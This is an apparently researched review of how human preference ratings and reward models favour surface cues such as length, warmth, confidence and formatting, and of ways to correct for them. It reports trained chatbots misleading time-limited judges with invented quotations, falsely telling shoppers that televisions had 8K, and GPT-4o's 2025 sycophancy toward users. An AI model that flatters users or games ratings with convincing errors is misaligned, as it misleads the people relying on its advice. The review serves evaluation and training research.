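When researchers have only ordinary answers, regression can help separate the effects of different features. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then estimated how each feature affected people's choices when the others stayed the same. Truthfulness made an answer more likely to be chosen, but so did matching the user's beliefs, which was consistently among the best predictors.

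No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. But even a 56% preference is worth 0.24 in reward, and at b = 0.1, training could raise the share of answers with that feature from 10% to about 55%. Features that GPT-4 didn't label or labelled badly may have influenced the results, so the regression is weaker evidence of rater bias than an experiment with matched pairs.

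Some influences on ratings leave no clear trace in the text. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site for comparing chatbots, notes that users may find faster replies more fluent or reliable. A reward model receives only the text, so if users prefer the fastest chatbot for its speed, the model could learn to reward that chatbot's style instead.

Removing a cue's advantage from the data can provide evidence that the cue goes along with quality. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers didn't win more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Length had therefore helped the model predict what people wanted, though this doesn't show whether they wanted the extra words or the extra information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models typically rely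 on several such features, each with some information about quality.

It also helps to check which topics a feature is preferred in. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) presents a method that groups answers by topic and measures whether the preferred ones contain more of a given feature. Lists probably improve the answers if they are preferred mainly in step-by-step instructions. If they are preferred just as often in replies to someone who has received a frightening diagnosis, the preference is more likely to be for the format itself.

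A reward model's error is clearest when it gives a high score to an answer that people rejected. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test of 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which people rejected the longer answer, which was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. If a reward model often scores these longer answers higher, the raters' choices in those pairs can't explain why. Some of the choices will be random, however, so even a good reward model won't agree with all of them.

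Singhal and colleagues also found that when their reward models confidently chose the wrong answer in the training data, it was usually the longer one. On RLCD, balancing the data reduced the correlation between reward and length only from 0.67 to 0.62.

### From general chat to professional advice

Most of this evidence comes from general chat, trivia, programming and school maths. Some questions touch on health or law, such as one about avoiding defamation claims, but none of the studies focuses on professional advice. The effects may be larger or smaller for that kind of advice.

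The problem could be worse for advice if lay people supply the comparisons, because they can judge a recipe or a joke more easily than a drug dose. Comparisons by doctors or lawyers should reduce the problem but probably not remove it, given the experts' choices in Ayers and colleagues' study.

Researchers could test whether a reward model's preference for warmth depends on who rated the answers by having patients and physicians compare the same medical answers, then training a separate model on each group's choices. Both models could score matched pairs of correct and incorrect advice, with each piece of advice written in a warm and a plain version. If warmth raised the reward by 0.30 in the patients' model and 0.10 in the physicians', the extra 0.20 would come from the difference between the raters, because the answers and the training method would be the same.

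## Checking whether training has amplified the cues

Even if a reward model gives higher scores to answers with a cue, the finished chatbot may not use the cue more, because training can stop early or other rewards can outweigh the bias. A researcher can check by having the model answer the same questions before and after preference training, then comparing how much of the cue the answers contain, how many are correct and how many the raters approve. If approval rises and correctness doesn't, the model may have learned to please raters without giving better advice.

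Suppose a chatbot answers a set of health questions before and after training, and lay raters say whether they think each answer is right.

| Invented results | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers that are correct | 60% | 61% |
| Approval of all answers | 55% | 68% |
| Approval of correct answers | 65% | 75% |
| Approval of incorrect answers | 40% | 57% |

Approval rises by 13 points and correctness by one. Raters also accept more of the incorrect answers, and discrimination falls from 25 points to 18. This counts against a harmless explanation, that the new answers are clearer and help raters recognise good advice, because raters should then reject more of the incorrect answers.

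The figures for incorrect answers should come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Training might remove the obvious mistakes and leave the subtle ones, and raters would then accept a larger share of the errors even though the model had improved.

### Judges with a time limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports this comparison with human judges. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the most common form of preference training. The models were small and are now very old, but the study is still one of the most complete examples of the test.

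In the question-answering task, a version of Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with a general reward model based on choices from Chatbot Arena, and separately with a task-specific one based on people's judgements of similar arguments. Thirty-five judges, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the story, but at about 5,000 tokens on average, it was far too long to read in that time.

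In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program by Deepseek-Coder-7B was correct, and they could run it on inputs of their own. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for this task, so they rewarded Deepseek-Coder-7B for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because students in a pilot study usually tried only two or three simple tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

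The judges assessed answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had written them. The table shows percentages before and after training, except in the first row, which gives the change in percentage points.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in approval | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate | 40.8 → 48.2 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
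| Wrong answers that judges accepted | 46.7 → 70.2 | 41.0 → 65.1 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. After training with the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance.

Carelessness doesn't explain the result. The judges used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540 before). The programming result is less certain than the others because only ten students took part and the increase in their errors was barely significant (p = 0.049).

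Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The incorrect programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. The study is good evidence that training can make errors more convincing, but it is weak evidence that length, fluency, tone or warmth is the reason, because an invented statistic changes the substance of an answer as well as its style.

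### Rewarding correctness instead

To find the cause, Wen and colleagues retrained the models with a better reward. They rewarded the question-answering model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Judges then assessed answers to 160 of the original questions.

When the same training method used an accurate reward, correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted increased much less than it had with the original rewards. This suggests that flaws in the original rewards caused most of the problem.

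On the question-answering task, however, the new reward also didn't depend on how well the model argued. Its explanations became unconvincing, and judges often chose "not sure". The control shows that a model misleads people less when training doesn't reward it for persuading them. Getting both correct answers and good explanations is harder. The programming result is more encouraging, because judges became more confident and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct.

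### A disputed result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the code for the question-answering task. During training, the code cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens. According to GPT-4o, about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models received none of the story. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to choose correct answers, but it could still earn more reward by arguing better.

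When they repeated the training with the general reward model, the language model ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, gave it and the reward model the full stories, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they used the newer model but cut the stories as before, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

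These results undermine the claim that ordinary preference training leaves correctness unchanged. They are weaker evidence on whether it makes errors more convincing, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human judging. A model that is right 72% of the time could still argue more persuasively when it is wrong. The researchers also did not retrain the programming model, but they found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

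*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that popular training software often shortens texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model simulates people who have no time to check a long document.

The argument about the reward model applies well to lay ratings of advice, because someone who rates an answer about a drug dose without knowing any pharmacology is much like a reward model that hasn't seen the story. Hiding most of the story from the language model is harder to defend, because current chatbots often know the relevant medicine or law. The most useful experiment for lay ratings would give the full story to the language model but not to the reward model. Neither team reports trying this.

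### A chatbot that knows more than its raters

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a similar situation in shopping advice. Their chatbot could see every product's features, while the customer had to ask about them. The researchers trained the chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, before the customer knew how the purchase would turn out.

The outcome score was −1 if the customer bought something that lacked a required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 if they bought a suitable product, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one. As training went on, satisfaction rose and the average outcome fell below zero. In one case, the trained chatbot said that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when neither did.

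Another language model simulated the customers and raters in this before-and-after comparison, so the comparison is not evidence about human approval. But the researchers also had 200 people use either this chatbot or one trained on ratings that took a simulated outcome into account.

| | Rated at once | Rated after the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
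| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average outcome (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely indicated which chatbot was better. But nobody in this part of the study used an untrained chatbot, so the table can't show how much harm training on immediate ratings did.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also tested preference training on shopping advice. After training, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, a reported increase of 48%. But the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead. Of these, empty rhetoric is closest to a surface cue. The other changes partly affect what the customer is told, as the false claims about televisions do.

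### Hedging before and after preference training

The evidence on confident tone comes from *Relying on the Unreliable*, which also measured how people respond to different hedges. For the study, nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families answered multiple-choice exam questions in 2023. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of answers indicated how certain the model was.

The researchers also tried prompts that asked the models to state their certainty, reason step by step or do both. On average, 20% of the answers then expressed certainty and 14% expressed uncertainty. Answers that expressed certainty were right more often than those that expressed uncertainty (53% compared with 32%), but almost half of the confident answers were still wrong.

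Given the same prompts, base models, which have only learned to predict text, expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while models that had gone through preference training did the opposite. A GPT-3 model trained to imitate example answers, but not yet trained on preferences, also expressed uncertainty more often, which suggests that preference training caused the change.

The researchers then tested a public reward model on opening phrases such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic phrases 0.82 and hedges −1.86. In the human comparisons used to train the model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of preferred answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%).

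So raters seem to have disliked hedging without liking emphasis, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that plain statements persuaded readers at least as well as emphatic ones. The raters' dislike was slight, but training can amplify a slight preference. A model that has learned to avoid hedges will usually answer plainly, but if a prompt requires it to state its certainty, it may use mostly emphatic phrases.

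The link to raters is still uncertain. They may have rejected hedged answers because those answers were worse, and the comparisons the researchers examined weren't necessarily the ones used to train GPT-3 or Llama 2. The study didn't compare human approval or correctness before and after training. Because all the models date from 2023, its percentages are a poor guide to how often current chatbots hedge. Counting hedges in a current model's answers to the questions its users ask would give a better figure.

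### Training a model to be warm

The best before-and-after evidence on warmth comes from training models to imitate warm answers, not from training them on raters' preferences. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) made five models warmer this way in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Their study can show how making a model warmer affects its correctness, but not whether preference training would make it warmer in the first place.

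The researchers instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts exactly the same. They then used the rewritten replies to fine-tune, or further train, models ranging from Llama-8b, a small open model, to GPT-4o itself.

All five models made more mistakes afterwards. On average, errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions reworded as questions about a relative, 8.4 on a test of common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same title (2026) gives the example of whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models label this a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack.

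The average rise across all the tasks was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tasks and doesn't represent the typical effect. The rise reached 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. Models trained to be warm therefore became more sycophantic as well as less accurate in general.

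The researchers tested several other explanations, including length. The warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. But adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

They also fine-tuned three of the models on cold replies, meaning direct, brief and unemotional ones. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 below, depending on the model and the kind of question. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the comparisons. Fine-tuning on these conversations was therefore not enough to cause the warm models' extra errors.

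The method for making the cold replies strengthens this control. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains that GPT-4o produced them by removing the warmth from the warm replies. If the warm rewrite had introduced factual errors, many should have survived in the cold replies and harmed the models trained on them too.

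The control doesn't fully separate manner from content, though. The instructions for the warm replies called for "sincere reassurance" and for validation of the user's feelings. A model could learn from such replies to tell people that they are right or that nothing is wrong, and the cold rewrite would remove that as well. The researchers checked only 50 of the warm rewrites by hand.

Instructing a model to be warm, with no extra training, also increased errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent. Fine-tuning for warmth barely affected scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the increase in errors.

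The study measured warmth and correctness but not whether people approved of the answers. Experiments on users of warm chatbots give conflicting results on whether warmth makes people accept more errors. This study adds the possibility that a warm model also makes more errors. The models in the study learned from a fairly crude set of rewrites. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, which might avoid some of the harm.

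### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that users had liked in tests. Three days after completing the release, it began to withdraw the model because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

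The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. It didn't claim they were the only cause, and it also named other changes, including one to how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said more generally that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

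Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of ordinary users liked the new version. Some expert testers worried about its tone and style or felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because the users liked the new version.

This is the clearest case of the warning sign in a widely used product, but only a partial test, because OpenAI published no before-and-after figures for correctness or for how often the model agreed with users. It is also better evidence about sycophancy than about warmth, since the model's main fault was endorsing what people already thought or felt.

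### Running the test on real advice

Of the four cues, warmth has the most direct before-and-after evidence in health, legal or financial advice, but that evidence covers only medical exam questions and comes from deliberate training for warmth. Singhal and colleagues showed that preference training can make answers longer, but they used general and programming questions. The evidence on hedging comes from exam questions, not requests for advice. For fluency, the closest result is that Wen and colleagues' model argued more consistently about stories, which is quite different from writing polished legal or medical prose.

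A developer that keeps both versions of a model could fill these gaps fairly cheaply. For example, it could have each version answer 200 questions from tenants. Lawyers would grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them, and lay raters would judge whether each answer was right. The developer would also count the words and hedges in each answer and have other readers rate its fluency and warmth.

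If approval rose more than correctness, the developer could rewrite the newer answers in the older style and show them to new raters. Suppose approval had risen from 55% to 68%, and the rewritten answers got 60% approval. The change in style would then account for about eight of the 13 points, if the rewriting didn't alter the advice.

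## Correcting ratings, training and answers for the cues

Researchers and developers who know that a surface cue inflates ratings can correct for it when they analyse the ratings, train a model on them, or show answers to readers. Each correction can reduce the cue's effect, but most have drawbacks, and none gives raters the knowledge they lacked when they judged the answers.

### Adjusting the ratings

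Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots with the Bradley-Terry model, which here gives a strength to each chatbot instead of a reward to each answer. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features of the answers to this model: their length and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. They called the method style control:

log-odds that A beats B = strength(A) − strength(B) + c1 × length difference + c2 × header difference + c3 × bold difference + c4 × list difference

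The regression uses the votes to estimate both the chatbots' strengths and the coefficients c1 to c4. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which chatbot wrote them, c1 is positive, and a chatbot that writes at length gets less credit for its wins.

The length difference is A's length minus B's, divided by their combined length. It is 0.33 when A has 40 tokens and B has 20, but only 0.02 when A has 520 and B has 500. If c1 were 1 and the answers were otherwise equal, A would win 58% of the time in the first case and about 50.5% in the second.

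Length had by far the largest coefficient, and formatting mattered much less. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first and Llama-3.1-405B reached third. But length explains only part of people's choices. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer would match 57.1% of the votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset.

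In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) also adjusted the ranking for the number of emojis and the tone of the answer. A language model sorted the tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. A positive tone had a strong positive coefficient even when the analysis left out formatting.

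In simple win rates, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena (the site's current name) points out that some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them, which probably explains this result. Few people want to be made fun of when they ask for medical advice, so an analyst shouldn't use a tone coefficient from general chat to adjust ratings of health answers.

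Analysts can adjust for other features in the same way. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that also adjusts for loading time. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies a similar correction to an AI judge by predicting which answer it would prefer if both were equally long. This raised the correlation between the judge's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. But the correction is incomplete. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a test in which one model's adjusted win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending only on the answer length specified in its instructions.

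### When the adjustment removes real quality

Suppose patients compare answers from chatbots A and B and care only about useful points, such as a warning sign to watch for. Each point takes 50 words and adds 0.2 to an answer's log-odds of winning. A's answers typically contain two more points than B's, so they are 100 words longer and win 60% of the time. Both chatbots write longer answers to some questions than to others, but only because those answers contain more points.

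The regression has no term for useful points, so it attributes their effect to length, at 0.4 per 100 words (using plain word counts for simplicity). A and B then get equal strengths, and A's adjusted win rate falls to 50% even though every extra word was useful.

Now suppose that the extra words are padding and the patients simply like longer answers, by 0.4 per 100 words. The adjustment would then be right. But the votes and word counts would be exactly the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to tell which one is true.

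Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. They hoped to run randomised trials. Matched pairs would separate these two effects. If patients chose a version with 100 words of padding over the plain version 55% of the time, padding would be worth 0.2, not 0.4. Subtracting 0.2 would leave A with an adjusted win rate of 55%.

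Style control also has no term for correctness. If raters can't tell right advice from wrong, their adjusted votes measure correctness no better than the original ones did. Asking for separate scores may not solve this either. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring several qualities separately significantly improved AI judges' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' evaluations.

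### Correcting the reward

The simplest remedy during training is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount of reward for every token. But it penalises a useful warning as heavily as padding of the same length.

Other methods change the reward model. Developers can balance its training data for length, as Singhal and colleagues did. They can also give it two outputs, train one to follow length and the other to be unrelated to it, and use only the second as the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes the original experiments with this method, in which the second output had almost no correlation with length and predicted people's preferences nearly as well as before. Chatbots trained with that output also wrote better answers than other chatbots did at the same length.

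A later comparison by Bu and colleagues, also cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that balancing and separate outputs both made the reward less dependent on length but worse at predicting people's preferences. On questions where people wanted the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. In health advice, this could affect a patient who asks for all the side effects of a drug.

Balancing lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points in that comparison, a much smaller drop than in Singhal and colleagues' experiment on the same dataset. Answers from the chatbot that Bu and colleagues trained on the balanced reward averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before this training. An AI judge preferred the chatbot's answers in 25% of comparisons and the rival answers in 45%.

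Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on matched pairs instead. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a particular feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They kept the original winner as the preferred answer in the new pair.

After this training, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

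The researchers attribute the two increases to overcorrection, which their method makes likely. The added feature always appeared in the worse answer, so the reward model could learn to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. A penalty would match people's dislike of jargon, but not their frequent preference for lists. Adding the feature to the preferred answer in half the pairs might teach the model to ignore it. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on the corrected reward, so their results don't show whether its answers would improve.

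### How removing one bias can strengthen another

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that after developers remove one feature that a reward model favours, training will exploit any others it favours. The covariance formula for training shows how this can happen.

Suppose again that the penalty weight b is 0.1 and that the starting answers' lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words. The model also gives each answer a confidence score from 0 to 100, and these scores have a standard deviation of 10. Longer answers tend to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.3), because the model adds explanations and hedges when its confidence score is low. The reward rises by 0.002 per word and by 0.006 per point of confidence.

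| Invented example | Change in average length | Change in average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No length penalty | +182 words | 0 points |
| Penalty that cancels the reward for length | −18 words | +6 points |

Without the length penalty, the reward for length lowers the model's confidence by six points and the reward for confidence raises it by six, so the two effects cancel out. The penalty removes only the first effect, so it stops the answers from growing but also makes the model six points more confident.

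Testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers wouldn't reveal this. If the starting model's longer answers were more confident instead (a correlation of +0.3), the same penalty would leave the model six points less confident than training without it. The reward model and its scores on the test answers would be identical in both cases. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves more generally that a tester can't always use scores on fixed answers to distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or removes real quality, even if the tester knows how good every answer is. The tester has to examine the answers the model writes after training.

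The researchers tested the idea by training Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, with no length penalty, a moderate one or a strong one. They repeated each kind of training four times.

| | Before this training | No penalty | Moderate penalty | Strong penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
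| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned when a user objected | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With the strong penalty, the model became more confident and less accurate on trivia, and its confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. All three changes were statistically significant. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the penalty had worked. Sycophancy (last row) didn't change significantly.

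This is good evidence that a length penalty can do unnoticed harm, but weaker evidence that it led training to reward confidence instead of length. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, and 15 of those 19 extra points came from lower accuracy. The researchers didn't test whether their reward model gave these answers higher scores for confidence. They also used only one model, one reward model and one set of training questions. The trivia result is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 29% to 52% for the strong penalty.

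A second experiment shows why an average across questions can mislead. The researchers tested a published method that estimates the usual reward for answers of each length and subtracts it. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers to a set of general questions, but rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, among answers to the same question. The second result is the one that matters for training, because training responds only to differences between answers to the same question.

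Some evidence also suggests that shorter answers can be more sycophantic. In an analysis of 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, so penalising length could favour endorsement. But when the models gave a separate verdict on who was in the wrong, siding with the person had no reliable link to length.

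The researchers reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to show that it removed one bias without strengthening another. They recommend briefly training a model on the corrected reward, or using that reward to pick the best of several answers. Developers should then measure the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the resulting answers, ideally with two different starting models. If correctness falls, developers can try a weaker correction. If even a weak correction reduces correctness, the cue probably carried real information about quality.

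### Hedging the answers that are likely to be wrong

A chatbot can also help readers by indicating which answers to doubt. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging a model's answers when the wording matched the model's own confidence. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much this depends on placing the hedges correctly. In their puzzle, a person describes a piece and an AI has to choose it from 24 similar ones. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which GPT-4.1 had chosen the right piece 36% of the time, and decided whether to accept each choice.

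Each participant saw one of five versions. In one, the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to add hedges to about half the wrong choices and none of the correct ones. In another, they added hedges when GPT-4.1's own probability estimates were widely spread over the pieces.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct choices | Accepted wrong choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
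| Message with an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong choices | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the puzzle | 65% | 30% |

When the researchers hedged only the wrong choices, participants accepted those choices 34% of the time, down from 59% with the description alone. Their ratings of how confident the AI sounded on those choices also fell, from 87 to 36 out of 100, which shows that they noticed the hedges.

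Acceptance of wrong choices fell from 57% to 41% when they were marked with the hedges based on the model's uncertainty, but the drop was not statistically significant. The hedges also marked some correct choices, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%, a difference the researchers didn't test. Participants in the hedge group were no better at telling right choices from wrong ones than those who saw only the description.

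The poor result is probably due more to the model's uncertainty estimates than to hedging itself. Of the hedged choices, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all choices, so hedging at random would have done almost as well.

This problem could be worse for a chatbot that is usually right. In a wider set of exchanges, Poelitz and colleagues estimated that hedging the more uncertain half of a model's choices would flag 57% to 68% of the wrong ones but also 41% to 48% of the correct ones. If a health chatbot with similar uncertainty estimates gave 90 right answers and ten wrong ones, it would hedge about 40 of the right answers and six of the wrong ones. Readers would soon have reason to ignore the hedges.

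The models' uncertainty was also a poor guide to when they might confuse similar pieces. Adding lookalikes to the puzzle sharply increased errors but barely changed the models' uncertainty, because they often became confident in the wrong lookalike. A medical chatbot could make the same kind of mistake with two similar conditions. When the uncertainty comes from a vague question, the chatbot can ask for the missing detail. GPT-5 did this on 17% of turns in the puzzle, and more often where the recorded choice was wrong (22%) than where it was right (11%).

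The experiment can't show how well hedges work in professional advice. Participants could spot some errors by comparing the description with the piece the person had asked for, but patients usually can't check a diagnosis this way.

### Marks, links and later feedback

A general disclaimer doesn't show people which part of an answer to check, and disclaimers had mixed results in Denecke and Gabarron's study. Marking specific claims may help people check the right ones. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of marking doubtful claims in long AI answers about people, events and science. One labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, U-Lens, ranked the most doubtful details, explained what might be wrong and suggested how to check them.

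Each of the 18 participants used both versions and could make five checks with each. With U-Lens, they made an average of 0.13 checks on claims that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the sentence labels. They also finished in 22 minutes rather than 29. Their judgements were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but that difference was not significant in such a small study.

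Better marks can also make readers less careful with the rest of the text. Some participants said they read the unmarked parts less closely, and one said they would never have checked an error that U-Lens had missed. No group read the answers without marks, so Mei and colleagues couldn't measure whether either version made people less careful with the unmarked parts.

Links to sources make claims easier to check, but checking still takes time. With U-Lens, participants took about three minutes for each check on Wikipedia. At that rate, a rater who checked five claims in each of ten answers would need about two and a half hours. A study that relies on links should pay raters for that time and record whether they open the links.

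In an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin, cited by Poelitz and colleagues, an AI's observed accuracy had more effect than its stated confidence on whether people accepted its answers. A legal chatbot could therefore publish how often lawyers had found its advice on similar questions correct. Developers can also ask for a second rating once the outcome is known. In Liang and colleagues' study, these later ratings separated good shopping advice from bad. A second rating works only when the outcome comes soon, as with a tax refund.

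### A checklist for using lay ratings

These checks are for someone deciding whether a set of lay ratings can support a claim of quality or serve as training data.

1. Read the exact question the raters answered. Approval of an answer, or willingness to follow it, isn't evidence that it is correct.
2. Have experts grade the same answers without knowing who wrote them. Without those grades, claim only that readers liked the answers.
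3. Make sure the set includes incorrect answers with the kinds of error that current chatbots make, and measure how much lower raters score them.
4. Use matched pairs to measure inflation. If a cue raises the ratings of incorrect answers by more than the gap between plain correct and plain incorrect ones, don't use the ratings to compare answers in different styles.
5. Report the results with and without any adjustment for cues, and explain why the adjustment doesn't remove real quality.
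6. Check that the raters and questions resemble the people and problems the chatbot will serve.
7. Before full training, do a short trial run and have experts grade the new answers. Measure their length, confidence, warmth and sycophancy too, and don't go ahead if raters accept more of the incorrect answers than before.
8. If lay raters can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones, use their ratings only for clarity and kindness, and base the reward for correctness on expert grades.
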